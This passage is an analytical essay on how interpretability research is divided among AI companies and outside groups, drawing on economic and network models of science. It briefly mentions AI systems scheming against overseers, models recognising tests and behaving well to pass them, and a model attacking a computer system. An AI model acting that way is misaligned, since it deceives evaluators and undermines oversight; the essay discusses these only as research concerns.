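### One approach or three

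Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, worked out in 1959 and 1961 when it is better to pursue several approaches in parallel than to back a single one.

Suppose three labs each back a different approach, each approach has a 30 per cent chance of working, and the approaches succeed or fail independently. The chance that all three fail is 0.7³, or 34 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is 66 per cent. If all three labs back the same approach, and it works either for all of them or for none, the chance of at least one success is 30 per cent.

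Most real approaches are partly independent. Suppose three interpretability methods all assume that superposition explains why neurons are so hard to interpret, and that this assumption has a 50 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, each method has a 60 per cent chance of working, and if it is wrong, none of them can. Each method then has a 30 per cent chance overall, and the chance that at least one works is 47 per cent (0.5 × (1 − 0.4³)). A funder who treated the three methods as independent would overestimate that chance at 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³).

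Shared assumptions can also make evidence look stronger than it is. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that writes ten papers, each with some evidence that its successor is not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals of its own. If all ten use the same flawed method, they may all be wrong. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the same worry about safeguards. They compare seven AI safety techniques against seven ways of failing, because several layers of protection help much less if the same problem defeats all of them.

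Nelson's example was a fighter aircraft. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 40 per cent chance of being good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds two or three prototypes at once, it is more likely to get a good design.

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, pointed out that Nelson had left out an obvious alternative. The Air Force could build one prototype, test it, and start a second only if the first was disappointing. The last column of the table adds $1 million for every month of development, Nelson's assumed cost of delay.

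| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Trying the designs in turn costs the least but takes the longest. It beats building three at once only if a month's delay costs less than about $540,000. The case for parallel paths is therefore stronger when time is short, and researchers who think very powerful AI may be only a few years away should find it especially strong.

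Another reason not to test ideas strictly in order of promise is that people keep changing their minds about the order. In 1942 the American government backed five ways of making material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, the perceived ranking of these methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the two favourites in December 1941, but within a year the government cancelled plans for a centrifuge plant because the method proved too difficult. It later became the preferred method for poorer countries. DuPont hedged on a smaller scale in its search for nylon. Its chemists made 81 polyamides in 1934 and took five of them further before the company chose between Carothers's favourite and Bolton's.

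In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) thought that pursuing several approaches in parallel made most sense when the advance sought was large, nobody knew which approach was best, and a prototype was cheap compared with the whole project. Interpretability fits the first two conditions well. It fits the third when researchers can test a method on a small model, but less well when they have to run it on one of the largest.

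But the Air Force was a single customer that could decide to pay for three different designs. Nobody is in charge of interpretability. If each lab picks the approach it thinks most promising, and they all read the same papers, they may all pick the same one, even though nobody decided that the field should have only one.

### When sharing results makes things worse

Labs that start with different approaches can still give them up too quickly. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model of how this might happen. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains the model with an example about doctors. The doctors know that an old drug works half the time, but not whether a new drug is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug she currently thinks is better, then uses her own results and those of the doctors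 she is in touch with to revise her opinion by the rules of probability.

The doctors learn about the new drug only while somebody is prescribing it. If they all go back to the old one, no more evidence comes in and they never discover their mistake.

An example with three researchers and made-up numbers shows why sharing results can be dangerous. An old method works 50 per cent of the time, and a new one works either 60 or 40 per cent of the time. The researchers put the chance that the new method is better at 60, 70 and 80 per cent, so they all start by using it. Each tries it ten times. The first is unlucky and gets three successes, while the others get five each, which isn't evidence either way.

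If they keep their results to themselves, the first researcher's confidence falls to 23 per cent and she gives up on the method, while the other two carry on testing it. If they share everything, her bad luck lowers everyone's confidence in the method. Their estimates fall to 23, 32 and 44 per cent, all below half, so all three stop and nobody ever tries it again. Yet a method that works 60 per cent of the time will give three or fewer successes in about one of every 20 runs of ten trials.

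Zollman found that researchers arranged in a ring, each hearing only from two neighbours, agreed more slowly than researchers who all heard from one another, but were more likely to settle on the better option. Some philosophers took this to mean that scientists might do well to communicate less.

Rosenstock and colleagues ran the model again with other settings, and the ring's advantage mostly disappeared. Zollman had made the new drug work 50.1 per cent of the time, which is almost impossible to tell from 50. With six doctors who each treated 1,000 patients a round, raising that to 51 per cent cut the ring's advantage to about two percentage points, and raising it to 53 per cent eliminated it. The advantage also shrank with more doctors. With 100 of them and Zollman's original drug, the fully connected group found the better drug 99.12 per cent of the time and the ring 100 per cent, but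 the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group.

Changing how the simulated researchers behave can even reverse the result. Rosenstock and colleagues cite other models in which full sharing does better because some researchers are biased, or because everyone occasionally tries the option they think is worse. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* changed other assumptions and concluded that the effect of communication depends heavily on context. A real research community can't simply check which version of the model fits it, particularly because that depends on how much better one theory is than another, which is what the community is trying to find out.

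One result did survive all these changes, which is that it helps if researchers disagree for a while. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend achieving this by collecting more data or having some people test an option they don't currently favour, rather than by hiding results.

Zollman's problem could arise in interpretability even though the field has a hundred or more researchers. If most of them work on whatever their team leader has chosen, what matters is the number of leaders, which could be closer to six than to a hundred. The evidence is also noisy, because people disagree about what counts as a success. However, anybody with a modest budget can pick up an abandoned interpretability method again because it stays in print, whereas an idea dropped in Zollman's model is lost for good. Nick Cammarata, for example, went back to the neurons of a 2019 image model and challenged the field's main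 assumption.

### What do researchers copy from each other?

Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, studied the common scientific habit of building on whatever seems to be working best. They ran 2,301 simulations in which simulated scientists collected data, fitted small neural networks to it as their "theories", and copied parts of one another's theories. The scientists could see only how well a theory fitted the data they had collected, while Louis and Dubova could also check it against the simulated world.

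The scientists consistently overestimated how good their theories were. When they strongly preferred to copy the theories that looked most successful, they discarded bad theories efficiently, but they searched a narrower range, missed better theories, and overestimated their own even more. They also overestimated their theories more when the problems were harder.

Something like this may have happened with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Their reconstruction scores were public and easy to compare, so a new group had good reason to start with the design that scored best, although the scores turned out to be a poor guide to usefulness. But Louis and Dubova's scientists are very simple, and can't distrust a score and look for a different test, as Google DeepMind's team eventually did.

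It may also matter whether researchers pass on their evidence or just their conclusions. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates the eighteenth-century argument over burning. One theory held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston and get lighter, and the other that they take up oxygen and get heavier. In the simulation, the burning solid gained mass. Eight scientists could measure only its mass, and eight only the gas taken up. When they told each other what each theory predicted, but not which theory they favoured, those measuring gas came to believe in phlogiston and those measuring mass in oxygen. When they also shared how much they favoured each theory, both groups settled on oxygen.

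Sharing conclusions worked there because half of the scientists had seen the decisive evidence. It would presumably spread a mistaken conclusion just as well. A researcher who hears that Google DeepMind has cut back its work on SAEs learns only the team's conclusion. If she reads the report on detecting harmful requests, she can see that the method that performed best needed labelled examples, and she may decide that the result has little bearing on her own problem.

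Groups can also keep different ideas going by judging them by different standards. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* describes a model in which, under certain conditions, scientists who judge theories differently reach better results than scientists who all share one standard. Google DeepMind's team judges a method by whether it helps with a safety task, while Gao judges it by how completely it explains a small piece of a model. As long as both are funded, a method that fails one test may still be pursued because it passes the other.

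### What big companies do better

Splitting people into smaller teams can lower each team's chance of success, which Nelson's simplest example leaves out. Suppose one large team has a 45 per cent chance of getting a method to work. If dividing it into three gives each small team a 20 per cent chance with its own method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49 per cent, so splitting helps slightly. If each small team has only a 15 per cent chance, that figure falls to 39 per cent, and it would be better to keep the large team.

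Some interpretability research seems to need a large team. Anthropic's 2025 paper on circuit tracing, a way of mapping how features inside a model influence one another as it produces an answer, had 27 authors. Inventing the method and building the software took the most resources, and a start-up could then test the method with far fewer. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tried it on a behaviour that researchers could already explain.

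The companies also have the strongest models and can study them before anyone else. Jack Lindsey's group could examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release because it worked at Anthropic, and its findings affected how the company judged a model that many people were about to use. A university group could have published the same findings six months later, but the model would already have been on sale.

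Companies also have records that outsiders lack. Strauss and colleagues list usage logs, safety incident reports, the data used in the later stages of training, and internal test results. An investigator needs most of these to find out why a model attacked someone's computer system.

It matters because outsiders have to take much of these companies' research on trust. Anthropic reports, for example, that Claude has developed something like a mental workspace, which holds thoughts that do not appear in its answers. Other researchers can look for a similar workspace in models they can download, but they cannot check whether Claude has one.

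### Released models and tools

When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone with suitable computers can look inside it. Much of the independent work on interpretability depends on this. The pseudonymous critic of Cammarata's claims about neurons used published weights to measure 23 models. Google's release of its Gemma Scope SAEs spared other researchers the considerable expense of training their own and made it easier for them to find the flaws in SAEs.

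But the strongest models are not available in this way. Some of the behaviour that most worries safety researchers, such as recognising a test and behaving well to pass it, became common only as models improved. A method that works on last year's open model may fail on a company's newest one.

A free tool also gives everyone who uses it a reason to work on the same approach. After Gemma Scope came out, a student could start work on an idea about SAEs right away, but she still had to build her own tools to try a different approach. That may have brought more people into the field while making their work more alike. A company that wanted to encourage rival approaches could release the raw records of a model's activity along with its preferred analysis tools, although the files would be enormous.

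### Money for unfashionable ideas

An outside funder can support research that a company has stopped. After John Pierce stopped speech recognition work at Bell Labs, ARPA paid other groups to do it. Pierce's opinion mattered less because he did not control ARPA's budget.

Interpretability has some funding of this kind, including from Schmidt Sciences. Training programmes have also helped people start new organisations. MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, reports that someone from its summer 2024 group co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

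These programmes do not necessarily produce independent ideas, since newcomers tend to learn their mentors' methods and some mentors work for the big companies. Anthropic has its own fellowship, and its fellows developed the new version of SAEs that Anthropic described in June 2026. The fellowship adds people to interpretability research, but these fellows used a tool that Anthropic had helped to make popular, and they published through Anthropic.

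A funder also has to decide which unpopular ideas deserve money, and most of them are unpopular because they are bad. If she asks leading researchers for advice, she will hear the opinions she was trying to get away from, but without it she may fund a lot of nonsense. Nelson would make many small grants for cheap early tests and save the large ones for ideas that survive. That works better in interpretability than in most fields, because a small model costs little to train. Having several funders who disagree also helps, since relying on one big funder only moves the concentration from the companies to the funder.

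### Letting outsiders in

Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outsiders regular access to records of how their AI systems behave in use. Academics with verified identities would get limited samples, approved auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. The law would protect companies that shared data and researchers who looked for problems in it. They compare this to the rules for American banks, which must report suspicious transactions and cannot be sued for doing so in good faith.

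There is no evidence yet about how well this proposal would work. It would also give interpretability researchers only part of what they need, because logs record only what a model did. To find out why, researchers need to see the model's internal activity, and preferably to change it and observe the effects. A company could let outsiders run their own experiments on its computers and take away the results without copying the model, but it would still choose who got access and how much computing power they could use.

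Outside evaluators who work inside a company, as some have at Anthropic, can catch staff deceiving themselves about whether a model is safe. They are less likely to advance a neglected scientific idea, such as a theory of how neural networks store concepts, because they usually come to answer a question about a particular model by a deadline that leaves too little time to develop one.

Permission to publish is another difficulty. Strauss and colleagues note that partnerships between companies and academics usually limit access severely and require the company's approval before publication. When a result is unwelcome, the company may refuse, as Google did when Satrajit Chatterjee's team wanted to publish *Stronger Baselines*. An agreement that let the company delay a paper for a few weeks to remove security secrets, but gave it no say over the conclusions, would meet most of the legitimate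 objections.

### Publishing failures

Google DeepMind's report on its disappointing SAE results is the best example of a company publishing a negative result about its favourite method. It described in detail an experiment that other groups would otherwise have had to run themselves. Negative results are especially valuable from a company, since outsiders cannot see how many things it tried and dropped.

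Published failures can also do damage in Zollman's model. News of a prominent team's failure spreads quickly, and a graduate student choosing a topic may not ask whether the team was unlucky. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023), which uses a different model, finds that when information travels fast, everyone drifts towards whatever currently looks best and hardly anybody experiments. Keeping failures secret for this reason would be a mistake, because other groups would probably repeat them. A team can reduce the risk by releasing its data and code and by saying which problems somebody would have to solve to make the method worth trying again. Google DeepMind's team partly did this when it cut back its research on SAEs.

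The larger problem is that companies may publish less of everything. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that companies published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may be withholding research from competitors, and that it has become less of a pure research lab since it took on Gemini, Google's main AI product. Interpretability may be partly protected, because a company gains little by hiding a way of understanding models and gets some credit for sharing it. That could change if interpretability starts to help companies make their models more capable.

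### Who is left to do the long-term work?

Both companies had sensible reasons to move towards near-term work, mainly that results had been disappointing and models had become more urgent to study. Together, their decisions could still result in a poor division of labour.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one team working on near-term methods has a 40 per cent chance of producing something that makes AI much safer. A second team doing similar work raises the chance only to 45 per cent, because the two mostly find the same things. A team working on full understanding has a 15 per cent chance. If each team considers only its own chance of success, both will choose near-term work. But the chance that at least one succeeds would rise from 45 to 49 per cent (1 − 0.6 × 0.85) if one of them worked on full understanding instead.

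Suppose that researchers elsewhere are already working on full understanding and have a 15 per cent chance of succeeding on their own. If both companies choose near-term work, the overall chance of success is 53 per cent. One of them would do more good by joining the long-term effort only if it raised that effort's chance of success from 15 per cent to more than 22 per cent. The companies' decision therefore looks sound unless a company's people, models and computers would add a lot to what outsiders can do.

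The long-term work has fewer large backers than it had in 2024, but it continues. Gao's group at OpenAI is trying to explain whole models, and Goodfire is studying neurons. Anthropic has also kept some basic science. *Reverse engineering* lists 30 recent papers and other pieces of work, including some that start from quite different ideas. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and Lee Sharkey have tried to break up a model's weights instead of its activity. Garrett Baker and colleagues look at how the parts of small language models respond to slight changes in the data.

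Much of this research uses small models, so for now outsiders can probably make a lot of progress without a company's help. GPT-1, Gao's next target, is small enough for a university to train.

If an outside group's idea works on a small model, someone will have to test it on a model thousands of times larger, and only a few companies will be able to. A researcher at one of those companies would have to take people and chips away from work that is helping with the next release and give them to an idea her own team may have decided against years earlier. The companies could make this easier by saying now what result on a small model would persuade them to try a method on a large one. Outside groups would then know what to aim for, and could cite that statement if they achieved the result and the company still said no.
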